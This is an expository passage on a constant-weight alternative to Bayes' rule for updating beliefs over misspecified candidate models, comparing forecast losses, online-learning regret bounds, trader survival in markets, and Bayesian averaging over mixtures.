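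When every candidate is false, over-reaction can make beliefs erratic. Bervoets and colleagues simulate a weight of 2 + 1/n for the coin with candidates at 9/10 and 1/10. At the belief that gives the closest mixture, 17/24, a weight of 2 would move the next belief to 1.20 after heads and −0.28 after tails. They therefore reset any belief above 1 to 0.99 and any below 0 to 0.01. The belief jumps wildly between high and low values. They conjecture that if the weight falls to 1 over time, the learner becomes certain of the closest candidate.

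### Choosing between a constant and a shrinking weight

So far the true distribution has stayed the same. Suppose instead that the coin lands heads with probability 2/3 for 10,000 tosses and with probability 1/3 after that. The belief in A that gives the closest mixture then drops from 5/6 to 1/6. The table gives approximate values for a learner who starts with a belief of 0.5 in A.

| Weight at toss n | Typical error in the belief after 10,000 tosses | Further tosses before the belief falls to 1/2 |
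|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.026 | 310 |
| 1/√n | 0.026 | 320 |
| 6.4/n | 0.009 | 6,300 |
| 1/n | about 0.05 | 220,000 |

The learner with a weight of 6.4/n has the most accurate belief before the switch but takes 20 times as long as the first two learners to get halfway to the new value. A weight of 1/n is inaccurate before the switch and slow to adapt after it. The first two rows match only because 1/√n equals 0.01 at toss 10,000. If the switch came after a million tosses, the learner with 1/√n would have an error of only 0.008 but would need about 3,100 tosses after it to get halfway, compared with about 310 for the learner with the constant weight.

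If the source is stable, the weight should shrink as the number of observations, n, grows. A weight of n^(−a) with a somewhat below 1, such as 1/√n or n^(−0.67), is safer than 1/n when the learner doesn't know how informative the observations are. A learner who knows when a change happened can restart the sequence of weights from that point.

If the source may change at unknown times, the weight should stay constant, even though the forecast will then always be noisy. A larger weight lets the learner adapt faster after each change but makes the forecast oscillate more widely. For the coin that switches between 2/3 and 1/3, the constant weight that minimises the forecast's average squared error is about 3.8 divided by the square root of the number of tosses between switches. This is about 0.12 if the coin switches every 1,000 tosses and about 0.012 if it switches every 100,000.

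A learner with a constant weight recovers quickly from a change only if it has kept some belief in the candidates that become useful afterwards. Suppose the coin lands heads with probability 0.9, so that the closest mixture is A alone, and then switches to 0.1. With γ = 0.1, the logarithm of the belief in B falls by 0.044 per toss before the switch and rises by 0.157 per toss after it. Recovery therefore takes about 28 per cent as long as the period before the switch. After 10,000 tosses, that is about 2,800 tosses, compared with about 10,000 for a Bayesian. The learner can shorten the delay by keeping every belief above a small fixed minimum, but its forecasts are then slightly worse while the source is stable.

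## How accurate the forecasts are, and the case against the rule

A learner who uses a small constant weight never settles on A or B, but in the long run forecasts the coin better than a Bayesian who becomes certain of A. The rule also never does much worse than Bayes' rule, whatever the data. The main argument against the rule is that a Bayesian who considers every mixture of the candidates usually forecasts even better.

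### How much the rule can lose to Bayes' rule

A learner's total log-loss on a sequence is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the whole sequence, found by multiplying the probabilities it gives to each outcome in turn. We can therefore compare two learners' total losses by comparing these sequence probabilities.

Massari makes this comparison by treating the constant-weight rule as Bayes' rule over the altered candidates described earlier, each made of γ parts original candidate and 1 − γ parts forecast. The starting point is the bound that led to merging when A was true. It holds for every candidate i, true or false, with starting belief bᵢ:

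learner's probability ≥ bᵢ^(1/γ) × candidate i's probability

A Bayesian's probability of the sequence is an average of the candidates' probabilities, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Therefore, on every sequence,

learner's probability / Bayesian's probability ≥ (smallest starting belief)^(1/γ)

With two candidates, equal starting beliefs and γ = 0.1, the right-hand side is (1/2)^10, or 1/1024. The learner's total log-loss can therefore exceed the Bayesian's by at most log 1024, about 6.9, for a sequence of any length from any source. With 100 equally weighted candidates, the limit is about 46.

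The actual extra loss from conservatism depends on the data. If the coin lands heads with probability 3/4, so that A is true, the learner with γ = 0.1 loses about 3.8 more than A in total and the Bayesian loses 0.7 more, so conservatism adds about 3.1. The extra loss comes closer to the limit when the candidates disagree more sharply. If one candidate is almost certain of heads, the other is almost certain of tails, and the coin always lands heads, the learner loses about 5.9 in total and the Bayesian again loses 0.7.

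### Why beliefs that never settle forecast better

Massari then shows that the rule beats Bayes' rule on average whenever its beliefs stay unconcentrated for a positive share of the time. Write D(m) for the KL divergence of a forecast m from the true distribution, and c for the closest candidate. A Bayesian's average loss approaches that of the best model on its list. The constant-weight learner is a Bayesian over the altered candidates, so in the long run

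average D(m) ≤ average D(s_c)

where s_c is the altered version of c. Since s_c lies between the forecast and c, and KL divergence is convex,

D(s_c) ≤ (1 − γ) × D(m) + γ × D(c)

Averaging and combining the two inequalities gives average D(m) ≤ D(c), so the learner does at least as well as the closest candidate. Because KL divergence is strictly convex, the second inequality has a gap of at least some fixed size whenever the forecast is at least a given distance from c. If this happens for a positive share of the time, the learner's average loss is strictly below D(c), the Bayesian's average loss, and the difference in total loss grows without limit.

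Below the threshold weight, the learner's beliefs never concentrate, so it has a lower average loss than the other rule. Above the threshold, the learner becomes certain of c and the two rules have the same average loss.

In the earlier paper *Price Probabilities*, Massari (2020) calls a forecasting rule "super-efficient" if its total loss never exceeds that of Bayes' rule by more than a fixed amount and, for some data sources, is lower by an amount that grows without limit. The constant-weight rule fits this definition at any γ below 1. Massari uses the term to argue that a rule can be rational because it forecasts well, and not only because it satisfies a set of axioms. That standard makes sense for someone whose work is judged by results, such as a weather forecaster, but it is less relevant to someone who wants to know what they ought to believe.

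### The average loss when the weight is small

Massari's proof does not show how large the gain is. When the updating weight is small, we can estimate the gain from the weighted log belief, which in the coin example is 5/6 × log(belief in A) + 1/6 × log(belief in B). The expected change in this quantity averages zero while beliefs oscillate.

Suppose the true distribution is a mixture with weights qᵢ on the candidates. For small γ, the expected change in the weighted log belief has two parts. The pull towards the mixture raises it by about 2γD(m) per observation. The noise lowers it by about

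γ²/2 × sum over i of qᵢ × χ²ᵢ

where χ²ᵢ is candidate i's *chi-squared distance* from the truth, the sum over x of [pᵢ(x) − p*(x)]² / p*(x). The two parts cancel on average when

average D(m) ≈ γ/4 × sum over i of qᵢ × χ²ᵢ

In the coin example, the chi-squared distance is 0.031 for A and 0.781 for B. Their weighted average, 0.156, is the speed factor κ from the calculation of the oscillation. The learner's beliefs never settle, but with γ = 0.1 its average excess log-loss is about 0.0039 per toss, less than a quarter of the 0.0174 for A, the closest candidate.

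The gain is similar in Massari's example of a fair coin with candidates at 0.4 and 0.7. With γ = 0.2, the formula gives a loss of 0.004, compared with 0.020 for the 0.4 candidate. The formula also works when no mixture of the candidates matches the true distribution exactly, if we replace the chi-squared distance with the average of [pᵢ(x)/c(x) − 1]² under the true distribution, where c(x) is now the closest mixture's probability of x. It then gives the loss beyond that of the closest mixture. In the match example, γ = 0.1 adds 0.004 to the closest mixture's divergence of 0.028, while the better candidate's divergence is 0.081.

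The formula starts to underestimate the average loss as the weight approaches the threshold. At γ = 0.349 it gives 0.0136, but a learner with that weight spends almost all its time near A, so its average loss must be close to 0.0174. Simulations by Bottazzi and colleagues show the same pattern for candidates at 0.3 and 0.8, where the average loss stays level for weights above the threshold and falls steadily as the weight shrinks below it.

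A smaller weight lowers the long-run loss but increases the loss early on. With γ = 0.1 and a starting belief of 0.5, the learner's expected loss is already lower than the Bayesian's on the second toss (0.054 against 0.061), because the Bayesian's first update is so large that a single tail leads to a very poor forecast. With γ = 0.01, the learner moves away from its inaccurate starting forecast so slowly that its total loss takes about 600 tosses to fall below the Bayesian's.

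For small weights, the total excess loss over n tosses in the coin example is roughly

0.12/γ + 0.039 × γ × n

where the first term is the cost of starting at 0.5 and the second is the cost of oscillating. The sum is smallest when γ is about 1.8/√n. For 10,000 tosses this is a weight of about 0.018 and a total excess loss of about 14, against 174 for the Bayesian. The best possible total for a constant weight therefore grows like √n, and choosing the weight requires knowing n in advance.

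### A guarantee that needs no true distribution

Computer scientists arrived at the same rule by asking how to combine forecasters when the data may follow no probability law. An opponent might even choose each observation to make the learner forecast badly. In their field, online learning, the aim is low *regret*, which is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed mixture of forecasters, chosen after seeing all the data.

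In *Soft-Bayes* (2019), Orseau, Lattimore and Legg derive the constant-weight rule from an existing algorithm called Prod. They replace each candidate's log-loss, which can be arbitrarily large, with a linear approximation that is bounded on one side. Their first theorem gives the same bound on how much the rule can lose to a single candidate. They point out that a learner who wants only to match the best single candidate should use γ = 1, because any smaller weight makes the bound worse.

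Their main theorem is about mixtures. For N forecasters with equal starting weights and T observations, a suitable constant weight gives

regret ≤ 2√(T × N × log N) + log N

on every sequence. The regret per observation therefore tends to zero, even against an opponent. The suitable weight γ solves γ/(1 − γ) = √(log N / (T × N)), which for two forecasters and 10,000 observations gives about 0.006.

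The guarantee is loose for ordinary data. For the coin and 10,000 tosses, it allows a regret of 236, whereas a well-chosen weight has an expected regret of about 14. The Bayesian's expected loss relative to the best mixture is about 174, which is below the bound, so the theorem alone doesn't show that the rule is better. This loss grows like T and the bound grows like √T, so the theorem does show that the rule is better from about 18,000 tosses on.

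The main alternative among equally fast methods is *exponentiated gradient*, which multiplies each belief by an exponential function of the same likelihood ratio. If the belief in a forecaster is tiny and the forecaster then does very well, the ratio is huge, and a single observation can move nearly all the belief to that forecaster. Under the constant-weight rule, no belief can rise by more than γ in one step. Orseau and colleagues construct a sequence on which the regret of exponentiated gradient grows almost in proportion to T.

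A learner who doesn't know T needs a weight that shrinks like 1/√t. Orseau and colleagues could not directly adapt their proof to this case, because large early weights can make a belief so small that it takes too long to recover. They solve this by mixing a little of the starting beliefs back in after every update, which raises the leading term of the bound by only a factor of √2. *Isotuning With Applications To Scale-Free Online Learning* (2021) gives a variant whose bound depends on the number of good forecasters instead of the total number.

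Orseau and colleagues also suggest running several learners with weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and combining their forecasts by Bayes' rule. For 10,000 observations, fourteen learners cover weights down to about 1/8,000. The combination's total log loss is at most log 14, or about 2.6, higher than that of the best learner. The learner with weight 1 is an ordinary Bayesian, so if one candidate is true, the combination still forecasts nearly as well as ordinary Bayesian updating. This largely solves the problem of choosing γ, but it requires fourteen times the computation.

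### What happens to traders who use the rule

Economists have long argued that markets drive out people who do not learn rationally, because better forecasters take their money. Massari tests this with a Bayesian trader and a constant-weight trader who have the same candidate models, starting beliefs and information, and who buy claims that pay out if particular events occur.

The model assumes that such a claim exists for every event and that the two traders are equally patient. It also assumes that total consumption stays between fixed limits, that neither trader ever gives a possible event a probability below some fixed minimum, and that both value extra consumption more and more as their consumption approaches zero. The conservative trader must know in advance that they will process observations one at a time, since otherwise their plans would be inconsistent and others could exploit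 them.

If both traders have logarithmic utility and start with equal consumption, the ratio of their consumption always equals the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the events so far. The likelihood bound therefore limits how far the conservative trader's consumption can fall relative to the Bayesian's. With γ = 0.1 and two equally weighted candidates, it never falls below 1/1024 of the Bayesian's. If A is true, the conservative trader typically ends up with about 4 per cent of total consumption.

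If the coin lands heads with probability 2/3, the Bayesian's average loss per toss is higher than the other trader's by 0.0174 − 0.0039 = 0.0135. The Bayesian's consumption relative to the other trader's therefore halves about every 50 tosses and tends to zero. Massari proves more generally that a Bayesian vanishes whenever some mixture of the candidates is closer to the truth than every single candidate and the other trader's weight is below the threshold.

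The result depends on the traders being equally patient. A trader's long-run survival depends on their average loss and the logarithm of their discount factor, which is the weight they put on next period's consumption relative to this period's. In the coin example, the conservative trader's advantage disappears if the Bayesian's discount factor is about 1.4 per cent higher. A Bayesian with a discount factor of 0.97 would drive out a conservative trader with 0.95.

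**Other traders.** A constant-weight learner can outperform a Bayesian in a market and still lose to a third trader. Bottazzi and colleagues add a trader who averages the last ten forecasts of a constant-weight learner. When those forecasts oscillate around a fixed truth, averaging cancels much of the noise and gives a forecast closer to the truth. In a simulation with candidates at 0.3 and 0.8, a true probability of 0.6 and γ = 0.35, this trader ends up with nearly all the consumption. The constant-weight trader's share also vanishes, though more slowly than the Bayesian's.

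When each observation depends on the previous one, the constant-weight trader still does at least as well as the Bayesian in the long run, but a much cruder rule can beat both. In one simulation, an event has probability 0.75 if it happened last time and 0.15 if it did not. A trader who restarts from the initial beliefs every period and updates only on the latest observation takes almost all the consumption within 100 steps. The true probability depends on the last outcome, so a forecast that reacts sharply to that outcome can be an advantage.

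Markets can also follow the rule when no individual does. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* (Dindo and Massari, 2020) studies an economy in which some traders give a constant weight to their own fixed model and the remaining weight to the market consensus. Each of these traders then holds what we have called an altered candidate, and shares of consumption act as the beliefs. The consensus becomes more accurate than the most accurate trader would be alone. This seems more realistic than supposing that anyone calculates the update, because each trader only has to defer partly to the market price.

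### Why not put a prior on all the mixtures?

The rule beats a Bayesian who considers only A and B. A Bayesian could instead treat the mixture weight as unknown, start with a uniform prior over all values from 0 to 1, and update it. The coin example is then no longer misspecified, because the prior includes the true mixture of five parts A to one part B. Bervoets and colleagues note that when the truth is a mixture, a learner with shrinking weights reaches the same forecast as this Bayesian.

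Thomas Cover introduced this method for investment as the *universal portfolio*. Its regret on any sequence is at most (N − 1) × log(T + 1), according to *Efficient and Near-Optimal Online Portfolio Selection* (2022), and no method can improve on this in the worst case by more than a constant factor. For two candidates and 10,000 observations, the bound is 9.2, compared with 236 for the constant-weight rule.

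The next table gives approximate expected total losses over 10,000 tosses, beyond the loss from forecasting with the true distribution. All the learners start by forecasting heads with probability 1/2.

| Learner | Heads 2/3 (no candidate true) | Heads 3/4 (A true) |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule, A and B only | 174 | 0.7 |
| Constant weight, γ = 0.1 | 40 | 3.8 |
| Constant weight, γ = 0.018 | 14 | 21 |
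| Bayes' rule, uniform prior on all mixtures | 3 | 4.3 |

The Bayesian with the wider prior does far better than the constant-weight learners when no candidate is true, and almost as well as the better of them when A is true. Massari anticipates this objection and gives three replies.

One reply is that adding the mixtures slows learning if a single candidate is true. This is correct, because the loss of the Bayesian with all mixtures grows like half the logarithm of n, while the constant-weight learner's total loss stays bounded. In Massari's market, the conservative trader therefore eventually drives this Bayesian out. But the effect is small. With γ = 0.1 and A true, the constant-weight learner has the lower total loss only after about 3,500 tosses, and it leads by only about 3 units after a million. If the coin lands heads with probability 2/3, the constant-weight learner is about 3,900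 units behind after a million tosses, and the same market theorem implies that the conservative trader vanishes. The reply is therefore convincing only to someone who is already fairly sure that one candidate is true, and that person could use Bayes' rule on the original list.

Massari also argues that some models cannot be mixed, such as a regression model and a forecasting algorithm based on decision trees. This seems wrong if both produce probabilities for the next observation, because we can always average those probabilities, as the constant-weight rule does at every step. Cover's method needs only the probability each model gave to each observation.

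The main difficulty with Bayesian averaging is computation. With two candidates, the average runs over only one number, and *Always-On Experimentation* (2026) writes out the formula for a prior that puts more weight near the two ends. With N candidates, it runs over N − 1 dimensions. *Efficient Online Portfolio with Logarithmic Regret* (Luo, Wei and Zheng, 2018) describes the running time as a large polynomial and offers a faster method with somewhat larger regret. The 2022 paper's algorithm nearly matches Cover's guarantee and runs on a personal computer with thousands of candidates and observations. The constant-weight rule needs only about one multiplication per candidate, and Orseau and colleagues doubt that any method that needs so little computation can achieve logarithmic regret. For very large sets of candidates, the rule's speed is a good reason to use it.

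Massari's remaining reply is that a Bayesian would never choose to add the mixtures, because someone certain that the truth is on the list sees no risk to guard against. That is true by definition, but the same objection applies to conservative updating. Someone certain that either A or B is true should expect conservative updating to make their forecasts less accurate. Anyone who adopts it as protection against misspecification already doubts the list, and can express that doubt by making the list longer.

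A better defence, which is not among Massari's replies, is that the source may change. Suppose the coin switches between heads probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 every 10,000 tosses. The Bayesian with all the mixtures weighs every past toss equally, so after many switches its forecast stays near 1/2 and it loses about 0.057 per toss. A constant-weight learner with γ = 0.04 loses about 0.003. A Bayesian could add the possibility of switching to the prior, but would need to know what kind of change to allow for and do still more computation.

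### When the aim is to identify a candidate

Oscillating beliefs are a disadvantage when the goal is something other than accurate forecasts, as when a doctor needs to decide which disease a patient has or a scientist needs to decide which theory to develop.

If one candidate is true, the rule delays the learner's decision. Suppose the learner acts once the belief in A passes 0.95. When A is true, a Bayesian who starts at 0.5 needs three more heads than tails, which takes six tosses on average. With γ = 0.1, it takes more than 100 tosses.

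If no candidate is true, the learner's belief in any one candidate may never stay above 0.95. Choosing the candidate with the highest belief works in the coin example, where the belief in A is almost always above one half, but it can fail elsewhere because the closest mixture does not always give the most weight to the closest candidate. In the earlier example of an event with probability 0.2 and candidates at 0.1 and 0.32, the 0.32 candidate is closer in KL divergence, but the closest mixture puts about 55 per cent of its weight on 0.1. Under a small constant weight, the learner therefore favours the worse candidate most of the time, while a Bayesian becomes certain of the better one.

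When the candidates are labels for hidden states, even the closest candidate may be the wrong label, so neither rule is reliable. In other cases, a learner can keep two sets of beliefs over the same candidates, one with a small constant weight for forecasting and one with γ = 1 for choosing a candidate. The second set adds almost no computation because both use the same probabilities for each observation.
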